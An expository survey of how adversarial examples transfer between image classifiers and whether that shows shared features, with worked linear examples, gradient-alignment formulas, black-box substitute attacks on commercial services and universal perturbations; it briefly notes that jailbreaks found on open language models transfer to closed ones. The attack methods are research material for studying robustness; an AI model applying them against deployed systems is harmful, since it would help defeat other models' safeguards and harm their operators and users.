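# Transfer of adversarial examples and jailbreaks between models as evidence of shared features

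## What transfer is and what could explain it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong although a person would not. The usual example is a photograph with small pixel changes that make an image classifier give it a different label, though it looks the same to a person. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and reported that many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some with a different number of layers and some trained on different images. Researchers call this transfer. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, can also transfer. Some that researchers found on open models, whose weights anyone can download, have also worked on closed ones.

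Transfer matters for security because it lets an attacker prepare an attack on one model and use it against another that the attacker cannot inspect. It also matters scientifically, because if two networks that learned separately make the same strange mistake, they may have learned the same features. But they might also make the same mistake because they saw the same data, because they have the same design, or because one was derived from the other.

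### Terms

The attacker computes the attack on a source model, also called a surrogate, and then tries the resulting input on a target model that played no part in the computation. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks on models whose internals the attacker cannot see, defines the other standard terms. The perturbation budget, written ε, caps the size of the change. Under the max norm, no pixel may change by more than ε, while under the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer chosen by the attacker, such as the label "ostrich" for a picture of a bus.

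Untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones, according to a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. A targeted attack that transfers is stronger evidence of similarity, because both models must make the same specific mistake.

The transfer rate is the share of attacks computed on the source model that also succeed on the target model, but researchers differ on which attacks they count. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, count only cases where both models classified the original correctly and the altered version fooled the source. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, count every image that the target classified correctly before the attack, whether or not the attack fooled the source. The two methods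 give similar rates when nearly every attack fools the source, as in the deepfake experiments, but they can give quite different rates when the attack is weak.

### Computing an attack

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply it does so. In the general procedure that Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, describe, the attacker takes a step along the gradient, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed outside, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats until the loss hardly changes. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy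 (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, makes do with one step. It moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the input, y is its correct label and J is the loss. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss for the chosen wrong label.

Tiny changes can do this much damage because their effects add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the score by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong, but 99% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

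### Two meanings of "feature"

The claim that transfer reveals shared features can be about input features or internal features. An input feature is a pattern in the input that predicts the label, such as a round ear in a photograph or a texture too faint for people to notice. Some input features are non-robust, meaning that a small perturbation can reverse their link to the label. An internal feature is a direction, neuron or other component of a network's activations (the numbers its layers compute) that represents some property of the input. Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that traditional machine learning uses "feature" for an attribute of the input, whereas researchers who study the insides of networks use it for a basic unit of a network's representation.

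Two networks may rely on the same texture but encode it quite differently. Superposition, in which a layer can store more features than it has dimensions, makes such differences more likely.

The universality hypothesis is the claim that independently trained networks learn the same internal features. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed it in the 2020 essay *Zoom In* and extended it to circuits, which are sets of features and the weighted connections between them. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) splits the hypothesis in two. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models share only common principles, and each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features of its own. The paper tested small networks on an algebraic task, combining elements of finite groups. The networks consistently used the same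 general algorithm but varied considerably in the representations they learned, which supports the weak form and counts against the strong one.

Other evidence is mixed and depends heavily on how researchers compare the networks. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that only 1 to 5% of neurons recur across GPT-2 models that started from different random weights. It also cites later work that compared combinations of neurons and found a high degree of similarity, even across architectures. Findings also differ for networks that learn modular addition (addition on a clock face). A 2023 study found that networks with the same training data had learned entirely different circuits for this task, but *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the representations behind those circuits have equivalent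 shapes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) offers one way to reconcile such results. It argues that two training runs produce the same features, but that these match only after rotating one network's activations to line up with the other's. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews work on larger models that found similar representations across data sets, across training objectives and even between vision and language, with the similarity growing as models get larger and better.

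An attack on the input would not depend on such a rotation, because each network's later layers read the features in that network's own coordinates. This makes transfer an appealing test of universality, since researchers don't need to align activations and can test a model whose activations they can't access. However, models with no internal features can also pass this test.

### Transfer between two linear classifiers

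Suppose two linear classifiers, A and B, each multiply an image's 100 pixel values by their own weights and add up the results. A positive score gives the correct label and a negative score the wrong one. Every weight is +1 or −1, and A and B have the same weight for 80 of the 100 pixels. Both give a certain image a score of +10.

An attacker who knows only A moves each pixel by 0.25 against the sign of A's weight. Each change lowers A's score by 0.25, so the score falls by 25, to −15. For B, the 80 pixels with matching signs lower the score by 20, and the other 20 pixels raise it by 5. B's score falls by 15, to −5, so B gets the image wrong too.

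If A and B agree on k of the 100 weights, B's score falls by 0.25 × (k − (100 − k)), or 0.5k − 25. If they agree on 50 weights, as expected by chance, B's score does not change. B changes its answer only if its score falls by more than 10, which requires agreement on more than 70 weights. This threshold also depends on the budget. If the models agree on 80 weights, the attack transfers at 0.25 per pixel because B's score falls by 15. At 0.15 per pixel, A still fails, with a score of −5, but B's score falls by only 9, so B keeps the right answer.

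Demontis and colleagues derive the general version. For a small change under a Euclidean budget, the target's loss rises by the product of the budget, the length of the target's gradient, and the cosine of the angle between the source's gradient and the target's. In the example these are 2.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to the 15 points that B lost. A fragile target can produce a high transfer rate with a source that it resembles only moderately, because only the cosine measures how alike the two models are, while the gradient's length measures how sensitive the target is to any attack.

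A and B have no hidden layers, so they have no internal features to share, but the attack still transfers. Transfer alone therefore cannot prove that two models share internal representations. Trained models show this too. The models that Szegedy and colleagues trained on handwritten digits included two linear classifiers that differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights. Attacks computed on the classifier with the stronger penalty produced an error rate of 87.1% on the other. Attacks in the opposite direction produced an error rate of 11.7%, barely above the target's 10% on its unaltered training images. The attacks that transferred well were also larger, with an average distortion of 0.1 compared with 0.062, which is the effect of the budget again.

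Training data can lead two classifiers to agree on most of their signs. If ink at some pixel makes a 7 more likely than a 3, any competent linear classifier will tend to give that pixel a weight that favors 7. Tramèr and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be with an attack that needs no source model. They took the average 3 and the average 7 and shifted each test image along the difference between them. The accuracy of a linear model fell from 98.2% to 39%, that of a deep network from 99.3% to 43%, and that of a convolutional network, the type designed for images, from 99.9% to 76%. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier proposed that deep networks are vulnerable to the same attacks because each resembles the linear classifier learned from the same training set.

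### Four things two models may have in common

Two models may be vulnerable to the same attack because they share training data, architecture, internal features or lineage. Models share lineage if one started from the other's weights, both started from the same earlier model's weights, or one learned from the other's outputs (distillation). Each explanation implies a different result when an experimenter changes one of these factors and holds the rest fixed.

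| In common | What the experimenter changes | Prediction if this is what drives transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The target learns from different data, with the same architecture | Transfer falls; it stays high between different architectures that learned from the same data |
| Architecture | The target has a different design and learns from the same data | Transfer falls; it stays high between models of one design that learned from different data |
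| Internal features | The target represents inputs differently, with the same data and architecture | Transfer falls; it stays high wherever representations match, whatever the data and design |
| Lineage | An independently trained model replaces the relative, with the same data and architecture | Transfer falls, although nothing else about the target has changed |

The candidate explanations belong to different levels, because developers choose the data, architecture and lineage, and internal features result from those choices. Changing the data will usually change the internal features too, so a fall in transfer after such a change fits both rows. It is harder to determine whether shared data produce transfer through shared internal features or, as with A and B, without them.

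Mamede and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to separate the ingredients. They trained 60 detectors of fake face images, combining six architectures ("backbones"), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They then tested attacks from each detector on every other, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, sharing the exact backbone raised the transfer rate by 22 percentage points, sharing the pretraining by 9 and sharing the training data by only 3. Under a second attack, designed to keep working after small rotations, shifts and noise, pretraining added 21 points, training data 19 and the backbone 13. Which ingredient matters most therefore depends partly on the attack, so a ranking based on one attack may not hold for others.

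The lineage row is harder to assess from these figures, because detectors with the same backbone and pretraining may also have started from the same weights. If they did, part of the backbone effect is due to lineage. This is less of a concern for the pretraining effect, since most of the comparisons behind it pair two different backbones, which cannot start from identical weights. Mamede and colleagues trained each configuration once and did not measure internal representations, so their results do not test the third row of the table.

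Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, separate lineage from data more cleanly. To develop a way of detecting stolen models, they used one set of small photographs to train copies, which learned from the original model's labels, and independent models, which learned from the true labels. The copies inherited no weights. On attacks computed with the smallest budget, the copies repeated the original's specific mistake 85% of the time and the independent models 42%. At the largest budget, the figures rose to 98% and 75%. The researchers had selected the attacks to make the gap between copies and independent models wide, so its size is weak evidence about ordinary attacks. Still, even the 42% is well above the roughly 10% expected by chance with ten possible labels, although the independent models shared only the original's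 data and had never learned from its answers.

Inherited weights seem to matter too. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness*, traced the fragility of fine-tuned image models to non-robust features that came with the pretrained weights. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes attacks on OpenVLA, which controls a robot from camera images and is built on the vision-language model Prismatic-7B. The most effective attack using adversarial patches computed on Prismatic cut the robot's task success to 33%. Patches from a model that shares OpenVLA's language component but not its image encoder left it at 44%, and patches from a model that shares neither were little more effective than random ones. Prismatic is also the closest of these models to OpenVLA in architecture, so this result doesn't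 show whether the transfer came from inherited weights or similar architecture.

Shared data do not guarantee transfer either. Tramèr and colleagues marked two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s, giving the pixels the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3. A linear model cannot use this mark, but a quadratic model can rely on it completely because it can multiply pixels together. On the original digits, attacks transferred between the two kinds of model more than 60% of the time. On the marked digits, each model could still be attacked, but neither model's attacks worked on the other. The models had learned to use different input features from the same data.

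The most direct evidence about internal features comes from attacks on a model's activations instead of its output. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that these attacks transfer only between models whose activations have a similar geometry, while attacks on the input data tend to transfer even without that similarity. If this holds generally, the transfer of ordinary input attacks is weaker evidence of shared features.

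The list of four is probably incomplete. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares ordinary classifiers with classifiers trained with adversarial examples, a common defence. The ordinary classifiers were sensitive to different parts of an image, and attacks transferred only weakly between them. The defended classifiers were sensitive to similar parts even when their architectures differed, and a simple attack transferred between them about as well as one designed to transfer.

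## The first transfer attacks on image classifiers

Between 2013 and 2016, researchers found that attacks transfer between networks trained on different images, between very different kinds of model, and to commercial services whose inner workings they could not see. They mainly wanted to know whether transfer happens and how much it helps an attacker, so few of their experiments separate the effects of data, architecture, internal features and lineage, though some results still rule out particular explanations.

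### Different training images

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves with no image in common. They trained two networks on the first half, one with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units and the other with layers of 123 and 456. A third network, again with 100 and 100 units, learned from the second half. Their attack looked for the smallest change r that would make the source network give a wrong label l to an image x. It did this by minimising

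c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1, and by trying different values of the constant c. An image altered in this way lies only just beyond the source's decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where the model's answer changes. The researchers also tested enlarged attacks, which kept the direction of each change but increased its typical size from about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1. The table gives the target's error rate.

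| Source | Target | Smallest attack | Enlarged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100, first half | 123-456, first half | 26.2% | 98% |
| 123-456, first half | 100-100, first half | 6.25% | 96% |
| 100-100, first half | 100-100, second half | 5.9% | 43% |
| 123-456, first half | 100-100, second half | 5.1% | 22% |
| 100-100, second half | 100-100, first half | 8.2% | 27% |
| 100-100, second half | 123-456, first half | 8.2% | 50% |
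| Random noise of the same size | All three | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

The smallest attacks barely transferred between networks trained on different halves, but the enlarged ones caused far more errors than noise did. The halves share no images, so the networks cannot have learned these weaknesses from the same images. They could still have learned them from the same patterns, since both halves come from one collection.

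The enlarged attacks also allow an early comparison of how training data and network design affect transfer. They produced error rates of 96% and 98% between networks of different sizes trained on the same half of the training data, and 43% and 27% between networks of the same size trained on different halves. This suggests that shared data influences transfer more than shared design, although the comparison covers only three networks, whose designs differed only in the number of units.

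In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST digits. Attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3 transferred between logistic regression models more than 94% of the time and between convolutional networks at least 49% of the time.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks with the same data and design, varying only the random numbers used in training, such as those that set the initial weights and the order of the images. They then combined the twelve into one classifier. Its error rate was 91.1% on attacks computed on all twelve networks and 87.9% on attacks computed on just one. The universality hypothesis would predict this result, but so would the simpler idea that all twelve had learned nearly the same function from pixels to labels.

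### Models without hidden units

Papernot and colleagues also tested attacks across five kinds of model trained on the same 50,000 digits: a convolutional network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a decision tree. The support vector machine was a linear classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The nearest-neighbour classifier gave each image the label of the most similar training image. The decision tree classified each image through a series of tests, each checking whether a single pixel's value was above some threshold.

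Attacks computed on logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42% of the time. Across all sources, the tree was the most vulnerable target, with error rates between 47% and 89%, and the neural network was the most resistant, with rates between 0.8% and 38%. However, attacks computed on the tree changed the images only about a tenth as much as most of the others, so the lowest rates may reflect weak attacks.

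Logistic regression and decision trees have no hidden units, so shared hidden units cannot explain why attacks transfer between them. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, concludes from the literature on transfer that different learning algorithms "learn a close representation of the input space". This is plausible if it means that they rely on similar input features, but it does not follow that they have similar internal features, because some of these models have none.

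Even the claim about input features is weaker for trees than the transfer rate suggests, because high transfer may have more to do with a tree's fragility than with its likeness to the source. Demontis and colleagues examined random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, trained to tell 8s from 9s. One tree tested whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack changed the tree's answer by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Training picks thresholds from values that occur in the data, so a pixel that is nearly always black in one class can get a threshold very close to black. An attack that changes almost every pixel will probably cross a threshold on every path through the tree, and random noise might do much the same. In a second experiment, on detectors of malicious Android apps, the attacker could add only a few features to each app, and the forests were much more robust.

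### Large networks and a thousand labels

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) moved from digits to ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They downloaded five trained networks: VGG-16, GoogLeNet, and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They then chose 100 photographs that all five classified correctly.

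Untargeted attacks computed on one network fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time. The attacks made large changes to the images, typically about 23 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. Random noise of that size fooled the networks between 14% and 33% of the time. When the researchers used changes of only 1.2 to 1.6, the attacks still fooled the source network on every photograph but fooled the other networks on at most 16% of them.

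Similar architecture made little difference to the untargeted transfer rates. Attacks from VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, while attacks from the two larger ResNets did so 82% and 79% of the time. All five networks were trained on ImageNet, so this experiment could not test the effect of different training data.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

When two models give an adversarial image the same wrong label, that is some evidence of shared features, even if the attack was untargeted. A fragile model may misclassify an image after almost any change, but fragility alone gives no particular reason to expect its wrong label to match the source model's.

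Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether different models give the same wrong label to an adversarial example. They altered images of digits to fool a maxout network, a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, and gave these images to two classifiers without hidden layers. One was linear. The other, a radial basis function network, scored each image by its distance from learned centres. When the linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified a digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the radial basis function network and the maxout network, the rate was 54.3%.

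Guessing evenly among the nine wrong digits would give 11% agreement. The real baseline is probably higher, because models favour some digits when they are wrong. For example, when a maxout network mistook random noise for a digit, it classified the noise as a 5 in 45% of cases and never as an 8. Still, such a preference seems unlikely to explain 84.6% agreement.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as support for their linear explanation of transfer. The explanation also covers networks trained on different images, because a linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the same kind of data. If it is right, an attack needs only to point broadly in the right direction and be large enough, and the exact starting image matters less, an idea that reappeared in later work on single perturbations that fool a model on most images. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged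 that linearity explains only some of the shared mistakes. Even the 84.6% agreement is not evidence of shared internal features, because the linear classifier has no hidden layer.

Liu and colleagues computed attacks on VGG-16 using ImageNet images and compared the networks' wrong answers. When two networks were both wrong, they gave the same label between 13% and 40% of the time. If their answers were independent and all 999 wrong labels were equally likely, they would agree about 0.1% of the time. Some labels were again more common than others, and "jigsaw puzzle" alone made up 7% to 15% of each network's answers. Taking this into account raises the expected agreement to about 2%, still far below the observed rates.

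Pairs of ResNets agreed on the wrong label 29% to 40% of the time, compared with 13% to 23% for all other pairs. The untargeted transfer rates did not show this link to architecture. Later experiments on the causes of transfer have also measured how often models make the same mistake.

For their targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues picked labels far in meaning from the correct ones. Attacks computed on a single network produced the chosen label on another network only 0% to 4% of the time, and larger changes did not help. The researchers then computed each attack on four of five networks at once and tested it on the fifth. These attacks produced the chosen label 11% to 46% of the time. They made larger changes, of about 30 per pixel value, but single-network attacks of that size reached 5% at most.

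An attack that has to work on four networks must rely more on what they have in common than an attack on one, which can exploit that network's peculiarities. The improvement suggests that the networks share some quite specific sensitivities, which single-source attacks rarely found. Having related networks among the sources also seems to have helped. The rates were 38% to 46% when the fifth network was a ResNet, with two other ResNets among the sources, but 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. The low single-source rates reflect the methods of 2016. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) cites several later attacks designed to make targeted examples transfer.

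Experiments with only two labels, including the ones that separate 3s from 7s, 8s from 9s, or malicious apps from harmless ones, cannot provide this kind of evidence. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that targeted and untargeted attacks are the same in this case, because there is only one wrong answer.

### Attacks on commercial classifiers

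Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google using a substitute model trained to imitate the target. They had the service label 100 images of digits and trained the substitute on the labeled images. They then shifted each image slightly in a direction the substitute was sensitive to, had the service label the new images, and trained the substitute again. Each round doubled the collection, so three rounds brought the total to 800 queries. Attacks computed on a logistic regression substitute then fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%.

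These figures show that such attacks are practical, but they give little evidence about why attacks transfer. The researchers had uploaded the MNIST training set to both services, so they knew the targets' training data. They had also trained the substitute on labels the target returned, so the two models were not independent. Amazon's documentation indicated that its service used logistic regression, so in that case the architecture matched too. Google did not disclose its method.

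Liu and colleagues attacked the image-recognition service Clarifai without training a substitute on its answers. Of the targeted attacks computed on VGG-16, 57% led Clarifai to give labels unrelated to the photograph, and 2% produced a label close to the target. For attacks computed on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged by eye which labels were close, because Clarifai used different labels from ImageNet. Distillation from Clarifai cannot explain these results, but the researchers did not know which images or models the company had used, so shared training data might explain them.

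### The distance between decision boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues measured how far they could move a digit before each model changed its answer. They moved it towards the nearest image of another class, in the direction of an attack, and in a random direction. For most pairs of models, the two decision boundaries lay closer to each other than to the original image, which may explain why slightly larger attacks transferred so much better.

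For one pair of networks, an attack had to move the image an average of 1.64 units to reach the source's boundary, and the target's boundary was 0.32 units from the source's. Even after the target had trained on adversarial examples, the two boundaries were only 0.63 units apart. An attack allowed to move the image 5 units easily crosses both. One that stops just beyond the source's boundary, like the smallest attacks of Szegedy and colleagues, may not cross the target's.

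Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on ImageNet when they mapped how their five networks classified images around a photograph of an anemone fish. The regions that the networks classified correctly had similar outlines, but only VGG-16's had a small hole near the photograph. An attack that moved the image into this hole would fool VGG-16 with a tiny change but would not transfer.

Tramèr and colleagues found that different models' decision boundaries were close together in ordinary directions as well as adversarial ones, and their models included logistic regression. Models that separate the same classes accurately may have to place their boundaries in similar positions, however they compute their answers. The boundaries were much farther apart in adversarial directions in only one case, when the source model was a support vector machine. The researchers thought this was probably due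 to how their version handled several classes.

### The number of shared attack directions

Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how many different attacks two models share. For each image, they looked for as many perpendicular directions as possible that would each fool the source. Suppose that a change within the budget succeeds if the cosine of its angle to the gradient is at least α. In an input space with d dimensions, the greatest possible number of perpendicular directions that meet this condition is

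k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

because the squared cosines of perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1. If a cosine of 0.2 is enough, there are 25 such directions. The count depends heavily on the budget: halving the budget doubles the cosine required and cuts the count to about a quarter.

With a perturbation budget of 5, an average of 44.28 directions fooled one fully connected network, and 24.87 of them also fooled another. These directions span a continuous region of attacks, and random combinations of them fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Two convolutional networks shared fewer directions. Of the 15.18 that fooled the first, only 2.24 also fooled the second, although random combinations still fooled the second 63% of the time.

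An attack is likely to transfer between models that share a large region, because it does not need one exact direction. But linear classifiers such as A and B could also share such a region.

Two models can both be accurate and easy to fool without sharing attacks, as Tramèr and colleagues showed using images of 3s and 7s with two marked pixels. Ordinary gradient attacks fooled the linear model, while flipping the signs of the marked pixels fooled the quadratic one. An attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both. They argued that any accurate linear and quadratic classifiers will share attacks on the unmarked digits, because both must respond to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7.

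### Gradient alignment

In symbols, with ℓ for the target's loss and ℓ̂ for the source's, the rule that Demontis and colleagues derived for small attacks under a Euclidean budget ε is

Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ₓℓ‖ · R, where R = (∇ₓℓ̂ · ∇ₓℓ) / (‖∇ₓℓ̂‖ ‖∇ₓℓ‖)

When the source and target are the same model, the cosine R between their gradients (the gradient alignment) equals 1, and the attack increases the loss by ε‖∇ₓℓ‖, the largest increase possible for a small attack within the budget ε.

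Transfer rates often depend on which model is the source. Alignment alone cannot explain this, because R is the same in both directions. In the experiment with halves of MNIST, the smallest attacks transferred 26.2% of the time from the 100-100 network to the 123-456 network and 6.25% of the time in the opposite direction, although the changes to the images were nearly the same size.

The source's loss matters in another way. Demontis and colleagues define its variability as its variance when the source learns from different samples of the same kind of data:

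V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

If V is high, an attack may exploit a quirk that the source model would not have if it had been trained on a different sample of data. Such an attack is unlikely to work on the target.

To test the three quantities, Demontis and colleagues trained targets and sources on separate sets of 5,900 images of 8s and 9s. They used several kinds of classifier, each in a simpler and a more complex version, usually by varying how strongly training penalised complexity. Within each kind that they could attack directly, the simpler version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. The simpler versions were also better sources on average, with losses that varied less and gradients that aligned better with the target's. Across pairs of models, attacks tended to come closer to the damage of a direct attack on the target when the gradients were better aligned. An attacker can thus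 raise the transfer rate by choosing a simpler source.

Gradient alignment is harder to reconcile with the results on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues found that the average cosine between the gradients of two networks was only 0.01 to 0.04, and concluded that Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation does not hold for models of this size. These values are larger than chance, since two random directions in a space of roughly 150,000 dimensions, one for each number in the image, typically have a cosine of about 0.003. But according to the formula, a step along the source's gradient should raise the target's loss by only 1% to 4% as much as a step along the target's own gradient. One-step attacks nevertheless fooled the other networks 75% to 93% of the time.

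A large budget can make up for poor alignment, because the formula multiplies the two. The attacks were also probably too large for the formula, which assumes that the loss changes linearly. As Liu and colleagues moved one photograph along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's prediction switched from right to wrong and back several times, which could not happen if its scores changed linearly.

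## One perturbation that fools many images and many networks

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker computed a separate change for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one fixed pattern, almost too faint to see, makes a deep network change its answer on most photographs. Some of these universal perturbations also fool other networks, and only this transfer between networks can show that the networks have something in common.

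The linear classifier A from the earlier example shows the difference. The change that fools A on one image lowers the score of every image by 25, so it fools A on every image with a score between 0 and 25. A therefore has a universal perturbation, even though it may share nothing with any other model. Deep networks are a harder case, because their gradients change from one image to the next.

### Building the perturbation

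The attacker looks for a perturbation v that meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ε and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is the label that the network gives to image x, ε is the perturbation budget, and δ is the share of images on which the attack may fail. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a sample of images one at a time:

1. Add the current v to the image. If the network's label changes, go on to the next image.
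2. If the label stays the same, find the smallest extra change that takes the altered image across the decision boundary, and add this change to v.
3. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that does not.

The algorithm repeats this until v fools the network on the required share of the sample. For the second step, the researchers used DeepFool, which treats the nearest boundary as flat, steps towards it and repeats until the label changes.

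Each perturbation was computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested on 50,000 others, and it changed no pixel by more than 10 on the 0–255 scale. The fooling rate, or the share of test images whose predicted label changed, was 93.3% for CaffeNet, 93.7% for VGG-F, and between 77.8% and 84% for VGG-16, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. It includes images that the network had misclassified before the perturbation.

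A perturbation computed from only 500 images, one for every two classes, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) reached a fooling rate of more than 60% with only 64 images by looking for small input changes that have a large effect on a hidden layer's activations.

A network also has many universal perturbations. Shuffling the sample made the algorithm produce quite different patterns for GoogLeNet, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.1 between any two. The researchers then trained VGG-F further on images containing ten of its universal perturbations. A newly computed perturbation still fooled it 76.2% of the time, and more rounds of this training did not help.

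### Why one perturbation works on many images

A random perturbation needs a Euclidean length of about 20,000 to fool a network on a typical ImageNet photograph. A universal perturbation needs a length of only about 2,000, and the smallest perturbation tailored to a single image has a length of roughly 50. Random perturbations must be longer because, in an image with d pixel values, only about one part in √d of their length points towards the decision boundary.

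If the boundary faced in unrelated directions near different images, even the best universal perturbation would be about as long as a random one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measured which way it faces. The smallest change r(x) that fools the network on image x meets the boundary at a right angle, so it gives the boundary's normal at that point. They scaled these normals to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix:

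N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ]

The singular values of N measure how strongly the normals concentrate along each of a set of perpendicular directions. A linear classifier with two classes has parallel normals, so only one singular value is above zero. If the columns of N were random, the values would fall slowly. CaffeNet's values fell quickly, so most of its normals lie near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports a similar concentration for handwritten digits.

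To test this explanation, the researchers picked a random perturbation of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the 100 strongest directions. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random perturbation of the same length from the whole space and 85% for the algorithm's perturbation. The subspace explains part of the algorithm's success, but much of that success remains unexplained.

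The same group filled part of this gap in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) by showing that the boundary curves towards the image along certain directions, and that many images share these directions. A perturbation along such a direction crosses the boundary sooner than it would if the boundary were flat. They estimated the most curved directions of LeNet, a small network trained on the ten-class photo collection CIFAR-10, from just 100 images. Random perturbations within the subspace of these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, about as many as the original algorithm did with at least 2,000 images. Random perturbations within the subspace of normals fooled it considerably less often.

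### The perturbation as a feature

Universal perturbations tend to push images towards a few labels, even when the attacker has not chosen a target label. For each ImageNet class, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded which label GoogLeNet gave to most of the perturbed images. The classes fell into separate groups, and within each group most classes led to a single dominant label. The researchers suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which would make them easy to reach from almost any image.

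Another explanation is that the perturbation contains a feature that the network detects very strongly. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested this on VGG-19 in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020). They recorded the network's scores for all 1,000 classes for an image alone, a perturbation alone, and the two added together. They then measured how well the scores for the sum correlated with the scores for each part.

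They first checked the method by adding pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases that photograph's scores also correlated more strongly with the sum's. When they instead added a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion" to images, the scores for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the image. An untargeted universal perturbation showed the same pattern less strongly. With perturbations made for a single image, the image still influenced the scores more than the perturbation did, even though the network misclassified the sum. The researchers concluded that a universal perturbation carries the dominant feature and that "images behave like noise" to it.

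If so, the attacker should not need images from the network's own training set. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted perturbations on photos of everyday objects from COCO and Pascal VOC and photos of scenes from Places365. They tested them on ImageNet photos and averaged the results over eight target labels. Perturbations made with COCO produced the chosen label 75.1% of the time on VGG-16 and 65.7% on ResNet-152, compared with 75% and 66.3% for those made with ImageNet. The largest loss across five networks and the three collections was about 7 percentage points. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the choice of background images still matters. Other researchers had already made untargeted universal perturbations without any training images.

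The detector also seems to contribute to ordinary classification. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found a faint pattern of diamond stripes that made one network classify almost any image as a frog. They also reduced images to their components along a limited number of highly curved directions. The networks they tested could often still classify the reduced images, which suggests that the networks rely on the same directions that make them vulnerable.

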